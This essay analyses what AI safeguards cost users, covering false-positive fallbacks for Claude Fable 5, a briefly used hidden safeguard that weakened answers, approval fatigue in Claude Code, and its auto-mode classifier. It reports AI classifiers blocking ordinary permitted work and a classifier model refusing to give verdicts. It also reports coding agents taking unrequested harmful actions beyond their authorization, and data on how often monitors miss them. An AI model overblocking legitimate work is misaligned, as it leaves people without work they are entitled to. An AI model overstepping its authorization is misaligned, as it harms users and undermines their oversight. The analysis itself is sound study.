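If a user's time is worth $30 an hour, each second of waiting costs about 0.83 cents. In the example with 50 tokens a second, the wait would cost 0.48 cents per answer with blocking checks and 0.03 cents with parallel checks. If each request is worth 10 cents, as in the invented service described earlier, a length limit that left 2.1% of requests unanswered would cost an average of 0.21 cents per request, seven times as much as waiting for the parallel checks.

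Some milliseconds of delay probably matter more than others, but this calculation values them all equally. A user loses nothing from a 36 ms delay they don't notice, but loses the answer's full value if they give up waiting for it. For every 1% of requests that users abandoned because of the delay, the invented service would lose another 0.1 cents per request.

None of the five papers measured whether users noticed the delays or used the products less because of them. Pal and colleagues chose their 100 ms limit so that users wouldn't notice the checks, but report no test with users. To find out, a service could add a short delay for a random group of users and compare how many requests they send with how many everyone else sends.

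## What do wrongly flagged requests cost?

A user whose request is wrongly refused gets no answer, while a fallback gives them a worse answer, though there may be no difference when the question is easy. Claude Fable 5 is an unusually informative case because Anthropic offers the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, and several independent organisations tested the version with all of them.

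### How Fable 5's safeguards work

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, answered the flagged requests. Developers who used the API, the interface for other companies' software, got a refusal unless they had switched on this fallback, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

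Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, whether or not they looked dangerous. More than 95% of sessions had no fallback, and Anthropic said that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and at launch only a small group of security organisations and infrastructure providers could use it.

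A difference between the two models on the same test should therefore come from the safeguards, not training. Studies of safety training rarely have such a clean baseline. But outsiders could not test Mythos 5, so the only direct comparisons come from Anthropic, and independent testers had to estimate the safeguards' effect from Fable 5 alone.

The safeguards also changed while people were using them. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both models later in June, and they returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Fable 5 then had a new classifier, which in over 99% of cases blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the controls. Many users thought the model had become less intelligent. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), an outside tester reran its benchmark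 within a day and found the model unchanged, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### A weaker answer or none

The testing company Vals AI met so many refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions that it ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists GPQA, the test of graduate-level science, among the benchmarks this affected most. The company also calculated scores that count every refusal as a failure:

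| Test | With fallback answers | With refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Refusals moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA but had almost no effect on its overall index result, so a customer who looked only at the index would miss the drop.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 prevented at least five-sixths of the loss that refusing would have caused on GPQA. The two GPQA scores differ by 37.6 points, so Opus 4.8 must have answered that percentage of the questions correctly. Even if Fable 5 would have answered every flagged question correctly, the fallback lowered the score by at most 6.8 points, the gap to a perfect score, while refusing would have lowered it by up to 44.4.

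A similar calculation is possible for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% with fallbacks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Without credit for the 23 of 267 tasks that involved a fallback, the score was 79.03%. These scores correspond to 227 and 211 tasks passed, so the runs with a fallback passed 16 of the 23, or 70%. Fable 5.1 passed 86% of the tasks it did alone. If it could have passed the flagged tasks at the same rate, it would have solved four more. On that assumption, fallbacks lowered the score by about 1.5 points, and refusals would have lowered it by 7.5.

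Both estimates probably understate the loss on longer tasks. GPQA is a multiple-choice exam on which many models do well, whereas Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grows as tasks become longer and more complex.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, comes closer to that kind of work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The difference of 5.2 points looks like the cost of a fallback, but the figures do not fit together. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which would give an overall pass rate of

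$$0.65 \times 22.8\% + 0.35 \times 17.6\% \approx 21.0\%,$$

and the published overall rate is 22.0%. A diverted share of about 15% would produce that figure. Perhaps the 35% covers a different set of tasks, or includes some that the evaluators later left out.

The diverted tasks might also have been harder or easier than the others. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 provides a rough check, with scores of 23.8% in the comparison on tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 24.0% in the overall comparison. If those figures cover the same tasks as Fable 5's, GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the diverted tasks than on the rest, so they were probably not harder in general. They could still have been harder for Fable 5 in particular. If the 5.2 points are all due to the fallback, the average loss over the whole test is 0.8 points with 15% of tasks diverted and 1.8 points with 35%.

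### The same model with and without safeguards

Anthropic's own comparisons avoid the problem of unequal tasks. The results for versions 5 and 5.1 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on its pre-release tests, and those for version 5.2 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Terminal-Bench-Science is a related test with tasks from scientific research.

| Version | Test | Mythos | Fable | Difference |
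|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 45% | 42% | 3 points |
| 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 points |
| 5.2 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 75.3% | 74.6% | 0.7 points |

The 5.1-point difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Mythos 5.1 made 660 attempts at the tasks and Fable 5.1 made 990. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the true loss could be from almost nothing to ten points. The differences for versions 5 and 5.2 are small enough to be due to chance. Version 5.2 also took a different test, so its smaller difference does not show that the safeguards improved.

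Paddo quotes Anthropic's launch page, which attributes the 5.1-point loss to "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" that intervened on some tasks. The system card describes the test as mainly science and engineering, such as physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and speeding up programs on AI chips. Paddo points out that none of this is cybersecurity. The loss therefore seems to come from false positives. The more precise safeguards in the released model may have reduced it.

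The loss from each fallback also depends on the gap in quality between the two models. When Fable 5.1, a better model, replaced Fable 5, flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8, so each wrong flag meant a larger drop in quality than before. If a lab halved its false positives but doubled the gap between its main model and its fallback, the total loss would stay the same.

For flagged biology requests, Anthropic narrowed the gap between Fable 5 and its fallback by replacing Opus 4.8 with the newer Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 points on an index of economically useful tasks, while Fable 5 with its fallback scored 60. A student who asks about cell division may therefore get as good an answer from Opus 5. Anthropic chose Opus 5 partly because it is less capable at advanced biology, so a drug designer whose request is wrongly flagged still gets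 weaker help. A fallback as capable as Fable 5 at that work would give no protection.

### Requests, sessions and tasks

Anthropic's published rates use different units, such as 0.05% of requests in the shadow test by Cunningham and colleagues and less than 5% of sessions for Fable 5. If each request has a probability p of triggering a flag, independently of the others, the probability of at least one flag in a session of n requests is

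$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of requests, the chance of at least one interruption is 0.5% in a session of ten requests, 4.9% in a session of 100, and 39% for an AI agent that makes 1,000 requests. The same classifier can therefore look negligible or disruptive depending on whether interruptions are counted per request or per session. The 4.9% figure is close to Anthropic's 5% only because of the chosen session length, since the two systems cover different topics.

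Flags are unlikely to be independent, since someone who asks one question about viruses will probably ask another. Suppose 10,000 sessions of 100 requests each produce 500 flags. If the flags are independent, they affect about 488 sessions. If each affected session has ten flags, they affect only 50, or 0.5% of the total. Clustering lowers the share of sessions affected, but the users in those 50 sessions may get little useful work done.

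Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. For Fable 5.1, it reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens. The first figure is a share of tasks and the second is a share of tokens, so they don't show that fallbacks halved. If answers to flagged tasks were half as long as other answers, a fallback on 8% of tasks would also produce about 4% of the tokens.

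OpenAI also reroutes some requests in Codex, its coding agent, to a less capable model. It expected this to affect a "very small portion" of requests, a forecast that is harder still to compare with results because it gives no number. It could mean one request in a thousand or one in fifty. If flags are independent, the lower rate would interrupt about 10% of sessions with 100 requests, and the higher rate 87%.

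None of these units measures how much work is lost when a request is flagged. LatchBio, which makes benchmarks for biological data analysis, found that on most of its tests the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In a typical case, the model had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, those tokens cost 9.5 cents. The time a scientist loses finding out what happened and starting again is probably worth far more. LatchBio recommends switching on a fallback to avoid losing progress, but rerouted requests still count towards the customer's bill, according to the news site The Decoder.

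### Losses concentrated in one profession

Fallback rates for Fable 5 varied enormously with the kind of work:

| Work | Share affected |
|---|---|
| Office and professional tasks (GDPval-AA) | 2% of tasks |
| Mixed tasks (Intelligence Index) | about 8% of tasks |
| Difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 9% of questions |
| Long agent tasks (Agents' Last Exam) | about 35% of tasks |
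| Biology and cybersecurity questions (Vals AI) | nearly 100% |

Artificial Analysis measured both the 2% and the 8%, testing the same model at launch. Both results are consistent with Anthropic's 5%, which is an average over its own customers' sessions. If most of those customers write software or business documents, the average will be close to the rate for that work.

Such an average can be low even when the safeguards interrupt some users in every session. In an invented example, a service has 1,000 users, each with one session a day. The safeguards interrupt every session of the 40 users who are biologists and 1% of the sessions of the other 960. The company can accurately say that less than 5% of sessions are interrupted (49.6 a day), but biologists, who are 4% of the users, get 81% of the interruptions. If the company improved the classifier so that it never interrupted the other 960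 users, the average would fall from 4.96% to 4%, but all of the biologists' sessions would still be interrupted.

Some losses at launch followed this pattern. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the coding tool Claude Code was switching models on him, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. These switches could happen on a user's first message, according to the same article. It is a second-hand account of a few complaints, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem was, but a broad biology filter would be expected to affect a disease modeller.

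When wrongly flagged requests are concentrated among a few users, the total loss can be larger as well as less fairly shared. A programmer who gets a weaker answer in one session out of 20 can usually repeat the question or check the answer more carefully. A biologist who gets the fallback every time has in effect bought Opus 4.8 at a higher price and no longer has a reason to choose Fable 5, even though the loss per request may look the same as the programmer's.

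### The hidden limit on AI development

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that deliberately weakened its answers, without telling users, when it detected work on developing advanced AI models, such as building the systems used to train them. The methods included changing the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal state with "steering vectors", and adding a small amount of extra training, according to the original system card quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

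Dividing the published rate of 0.03% by the 0.1% of organisations that received all the weakened answers better shows what an affected organisation would experience. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, Anthropic would be weakening 30% of the answers those organisations received. The share is probably lower, because AI developers are likely to use the model more than most customers do. At ten times the average traffic, it would be 3%, which is a hundred times the published rate.

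A false positive does more harm when the safeguard is hidden, because the user may build on a weakened answer instead of taking the question to another model, as they could after a refusal or a fallback notice. Hidden safeguards also harm people whose answers Anthropic never altered, because they cannot rule out that it did. A researcher who gets a poor result from Fable 5 has to consider whether the idea was bad, the model failed by itself or the safeguard interfered.

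AI researchers and policy experts objected to the policy within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried, so the technology would advance anyway and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, argued that limits on AI work also hold back medical research that depends on it.

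Anthropic reversed the policy within days. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as for cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic's revised system card records the change. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust enough takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called choosing the invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

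The reversal could have moved the published rate and the realized cost in opposite directions. Making the safeguard visible may have increased the number of harmless requests it caught, but it also let users see each intervention and work around it. Everyone else could trust that Anthropic had not secretly weakened their answers.

### False positives and work blocked on purpose

Anthropic's August update to the biology safeguards, which it announced on 7 August, divides biology requests into four groups:

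- clearly harmful requests, which the classifier should block;
- dual-use requests, which could serve either medicine or weapons, and which it also blocks on purpose;
- requests in a safety margin, which are very likely harmless but close enough to the dual-use group that the classifier blocks them to be careful;
- clearly harmless requests, which it should allow.

Harmful and dual-use work are hard to tell apart because the same steps can serve both. Anthropic's examples include live vaccines, which require growing the pathogen they protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on toxic components of snake venom. At launch, the safety margin covered almost all of biology. For the update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment and retrained the classifier.

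In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users should get Fable 5's own answers to far more questions about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology. The nurse from the earlier example would probably benefit. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

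The 85% applies only to biology, so the fall in all fallbacks must be smaller unless other fallbacks also fell. If half of all fallbacks had been about biology and the rest had not changed, the total would have fallen by 42.5%. The improvement is also unlikely to be even across users. Suppose 90 of every 100 daily biology fallbacks came from everyday questions and ten from professional research. If the total fell to 15 but all ten professional requests were still blocked, everyday fallbacks would drop from 90 to five and researchers would see no improvement. Their share of biology fallbacks would rise from a tenth to two-thirds.

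In a news article at the time, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) described the improvement and wrote that the excessive blocking before it had become a running joke, and that users had reported harmless requests stopping their sessions mid-task.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported 60% fewer false positives for cybersecurity and about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of the improvement came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for weaknesses in a program's source code, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Fable 5.1 still may not write attacks that use those weaknesses, test whether it can break into a system, or search for weaknesses in compiled programs, whose source code the user may not have.

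A change of policy and a better classifier can produce the same fall in interventions. Suppose Fable 5's safeguards intervened 100 times in some period, 30 of them because users were looking for weaknesses in source code, which is now permitted. The policy change alone would remove those 30, so the classifier would have to eliminate only 30 of the other 70 (43%) for interventions to fall by 60%. Users benefit equally from both changes, but allowing more work may also reduce protection, which a more accurate classifier need not do.

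Anthropic's use of "false positive" also varies. The August update applies the term to harmless requests in the safety margin. The system card for Fable 5.1 applies it to requests that the classifier is not intended to block, and explains that Anthropic chose a wider margin because the model is better at cyberattacks. By the system card's definition, a lab could widen the margin and block more harmless work without adding any false positives. Realized cost includes the lost value of all the harmless work blocked, whether or not the lab intended to block it.

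Even after the changes, Fable 5.1 blocked more defensive programming, such as repairing known weaknesses, than Opus 5 did. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, still sends most flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5.

### Could the caution be worth it?

Anthropic's main reply to complaints about flagged biology requests is that misuse could be catastrophic. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. Skilled attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so a filter that allowed every request with a plausible explanation would stop few of them.

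This is a good argument for blocking some dual-use work, because a small reduction in the probability of a large enough harm can outweigh many lost hours of honest research. But it does not establish how much the filter should block. Stopping Fable 5 from explaining a blood test protects people only if answering such questions helps an attacker or the classifier cannot distinguish them from dangerous ones. Anthropic claimed only that waiting for a narrower filter would have delayed the release, not that everyday biology was dangerous.

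The critics therefore have a stronger case against the safety margin than against the restrictions on virology. The August update supports them, since Anthropic removed most biology fallbacks and reported that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests. This suggests that much of the initial burden on users gave Anthropic time to improve the classifier rather than lasting protection. The original filter may still have been justified, because the better classifier did not exist in June.

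The reply about biological weapons also doesn't apply to the hidden limit on AI development. Anthropic set that limit because it did not want to speed up the work of the companies most willing to break its terms of service. Howard's objection is about who gains power when one company can use a model for research and others cannot. Lowering the false positive rate or making the fallback visible would not address that objection.

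Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the company's Fable 5 when it was released but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### How much can trusted access recover?

A better classifier can reduce false positives, but it cannot distinguish someone who works on vaccines from someone who works on weapons when both ask about a virus. Trusted-access programmes are meant to solve this by checking the user. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved scientists a version of Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research, and its Cyber Verification Program does something similar for security work.

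These programmes grew slowly. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to gain access in the following weeks. Twelve weeks later, it had enrolled its first participants in the life sciences programme, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of organisations in the United States. The cybersecurity programme offered Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions but did not yet include Mythos. By November, when version 5.2 came out, security teams could also apply for Mythos 5.2. The work researchers lose while waiting for approval is part of the realized cost, even if they later get full access.

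An invented example shows how quickly the recoverable share shrinks. Suppose safeguards cost users $1,000 a day, of which $700 falls on professional researchers and $300 on students, patients and other people who would not qualify. If the programme admits organisations that account for half of the professional loss, and lifts the safeguards responsible for 80% of what those organisations lose, it recovers

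$$\$700 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = \$280,$$

or 28% of the total. The time that applicants and reviewers spend on applications reduces this further.

How many safeguards a programme lifts matters because a researcher may trigger more than one kind. The life sciences programme leaves the other safeguards in place, so a computational biologist who writes fast programs for AI chips could have permission to do the biology and still lose work to the cybersecurity classifier, as seems to have happened on some Terminal-Bench tasks. Paddo found two comments about the cybersecurity programme in an online discussion. One participant said they still could not use Fable to write software that detects attacks, and another commenter said that Anthropic lifts the safeguards for whole organisations, not individual users. Two comments are weak evidence, but they suggest questions for a study of the programme.

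Access without safeguards may matter more than access to the best model. On Anthropic's test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%. A scientist whom Anthropic approved only for Opus 5.5 without safeguards would still get most of the benefit on this task. The difference was larger for finding known software weaknesses, 89.6% against 81.3%.

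Anthropic also offers some of the restricted capability without giving users direct access to the model. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for weaknesses and suggest repairs for a person to review. All customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it, so a company does not have to qualify as a security organisation. But the product covers only this task, and a customer who wants Mythos to investigate an attack or test a network still has to apply.

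## How do users respond to safety measures that get in their way?

A scientist whose requests Fable 5 keeps sending to a fallback can apply for special access and wait. Most users who run into a safety measure can respond more quickly by clicking past it, switching it off or taking the work elsewhere. The best-documented case is the approval prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent asks for approval before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). On paper, each prompt takes one click and ensures that a human checks the action.

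### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

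The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review commands, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful person still approves 99.9% of them. A better hint is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of individual actions, although they may have rejected some plans for the approach rather than the danger.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of a faster tool.

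Developers who are careful in general don't seem much less likely to approve an agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% often approved at least one type of action this way. The figure was 61% among those who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote, not significantly lower than the 67% among everyone else. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the difference remained.

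### The planted command

To find out what the prompts protect against, Anthropic tested whether users would reject a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew that they were in a coding study and that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing harmful.

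Testers rejected only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they rejected. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), so the testers would have added almost nothing to auto mode. Their rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

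Some features of the study could make people look more careless than they are. The testers worked on an artificial codebase with nothing of their own at risk, and people paid to complete a session have a reason to hurry. The decline over a session may partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly see more of them. Anthropic also commissioned and published the study, and it sells the product that came out ahead. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to be chance, and testers who know they are being evaluated might be more careful than usual.

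People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The 34 participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond what the user had asked for. Their task was easier because they saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and seven deserved a refusal. A developer may see hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one.

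Claude Code's prompts also show the command rather than what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Because the reports only cover cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often review works. Better information may help, though. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without scrutiny.

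### How a workaround makes a measure look cheap

The on-paper estimate assumes that users respond to each prompt in the time it takes to click and also read it carefully, but few do both. In Yan's experiment, participants took an average of 142 seconds to decide on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day, and that clicking without reading takes one second. The protection figures below are invented, though not far from those in the two experiments.

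| Response | Time per day | Cost at $30 an hour | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt | 13 min 20 s | $6.67 | 60% |
| Clicks without reading | 1 min 40 s | $0.83 | 10% |
| Switches the prompts off | 0 | $0 | 0% |

In a team of ten, two people read the safety prompts, five click through them without reading and three have switched them off. The prompts cost an average of $1.75 per person per day and stop 17% of dangerous commands. Some months later, nobody reads the prompts, six people click through them and four have switched them off. The average cost has dropped to $0.50, and the prompts now stop only 6% of dangerous commands. A manager who tracked only the time spent on prompts would conclude that they had become 71% cheaper, when the cost had fallen because people had stopped reading them or switched them off.

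For the same reason, the 13.6% in Anthropic's study is probably too high for Claude Code as a whole, because it covers only people who saw a prompt. If a quarter of sessions show no prompts, and dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, manual approval stops about 10% of those commands. Permission rules reduce that share further. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do.

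Showing fewer prompts may not restore people's attention. Yan had a second group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people asked to approve every action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. The group that set rules saved about 13 seconds, including the time to set them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

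### Replacing the person with a classifier

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans that August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it worked at launch:

1. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without a check.
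2. For everything else, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, and gives a quick yes or no.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model looks again and reasons before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and tries another way.

The second check makes the classifier less disruptive but also less protective. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the quick first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two checks together 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, adding the second check raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two checks together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip the checks and "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully.

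How much a wrong block disrupts a task depends on what happens next. In a long task with 500 checked actions, an error rate of 0.4% gives two wrong blocks on average, and the chance of at least one is about 87% if the errors are independent. If each block ended the session, only 13% of such tasks would finish. If the agent instead loses 30 seconds finding another way, the average task takes a minute longer. Claude Code hands over to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. When nobody is there to ask, as in a scheduled job, the session ends, so wrong blocks can leave the task unfinished.

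The classifier also uses extra tokens. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, predicted a "small impact" on tokens, cost and delay but gave no figure. A similar approver in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tries out each command in an isolated copy of the system, took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision and cost about two cents per task. In August, Anthropic stopped charging individual and team customers for the classifier's tokens. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, it did the same for business and developer customers in September. These changes moved part of the realized cost from customers to Anthropic, which still has to run the classifier.

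#### An independent test

The 0.4% figure may not apply to other people's work. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code 128 routine maintenance tasks. Many were vaguely worded, such as a request to delete old files for a range of projects that didn't say whose files to delete. The classifier blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions (37%) and allowed 13 of 24 actions that exceeded what the user had authorized (54%). On a separate set of banking and messaging tasks, it wrongly blocked about 12%.

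The samples are small, and the tasks are deliberately difficult. Most of the forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the classifier had no access to them. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to touch and resubmitted the same actions, misses fell from 67% to 8% and wrong blocks from 42% to 2%. (The starting figures differ from those above because the classifier's output for the same action can vary between runs.) Users can therefore reduce both kinds of error by writing more precise requests, but the time they spend doing so is also a cost of the measure.

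These results suggest that auto mode is best at stopping actions that are dangerous no matter who asks for them. It blocked 89% of the planted commands, 83% of the real cases of overstepping and 46% of the actions in the vaguely worded tasks. In the vaguely worded tasks, whether an action was dangerous depended on what the user meant, which the user knows best. No study has yet compared people with the classifier on such tasks.

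A stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced the model behind Claude Code's classifier with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from ten of 24 to one. But the new model refused to give a verdict on any action that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On the banking and messaging tasks, wrong blocks rose from 23 of 224 to 134.

Another way to avoid permission prompts is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and network connections an agent can reach. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Willison trusts these fixed limits more than an AI check, which may produce different results for the same input. However, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new tool, and a task that needs wider access will not run inside it.

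### Do auto mode's users get more done?

Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). If removing the approval prompts caused the whole difference, manual approval had been reducing its users' output by a fifth, far more than the time spent clicking would explain. This is possible because an agent that stops for approval after its user has gone home does nothing until morning. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests waiting.

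But the adopters chose auto mode themselves. The Nuro engineer had begun building his own automatic approver before Anthropic released one, and someone that keen would probably have shipped more code than his colleagues anyway. Only a comparison that accounts for self-selection, such as a randomized trial, could show how much of the 25% comes from auto mode. Pull requests are also a rough measure of value, because splitting one change into two doubles the count. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain as they used agents.

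Self-selection also affects Anthropic's evidence on harm in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But some people switch to manual approval for their riskiest work. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he does so whenever a session touches live systems, where an agent can do the most damage. Manual sessions could therefore contain serious harm more often even if manual approval were the safer method.

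Gusto also found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block, so mistakes alone could account for the figure.

### Customers who stay away

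Some customers cannot bypass a safety measure, so they avoid the product. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered the model. Anthropic said it would use the data to detect attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false positives, not to train models. Consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic already kept their data, but the change affected organizations with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not store their prompts or answers.

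The retention rule had no obvious cost on paper, because it didn't block requests by their content, lower benchmark scores or delay answers. But on Amazon's cloud service, an account set to zero retention got an error message instead of an answer if it called a model that required retention. Customers who knew this would not have tried, and Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions with a fallback could not include the sessions they never started.

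ARC Prize, a foundation that tests abstract reasoning in AI, was one of the organizations that stayed away from Fable 5. It keeps some of its test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, and it requires zero data retention from every company whose models it tests. It therefore declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports, but offered to publish results if it could test without handing over the questions. In July it published verified scores for Claude Opus 5, including a record 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, so its objection was to the data retention rule, not to Anthropic. The lack of Fable 5 results mainly affected people who use the scores to compare models, and nobody records that loss.

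Companies probably lost work worth much more. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), published on 1 September, acknowledges that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using models that retained their data. A bank that lets a new supplier store its data may have to notify all its customers and change their contracts. Anthropic's solution was to let business customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems could still search for misuse. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. The storage was available by 23 November, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

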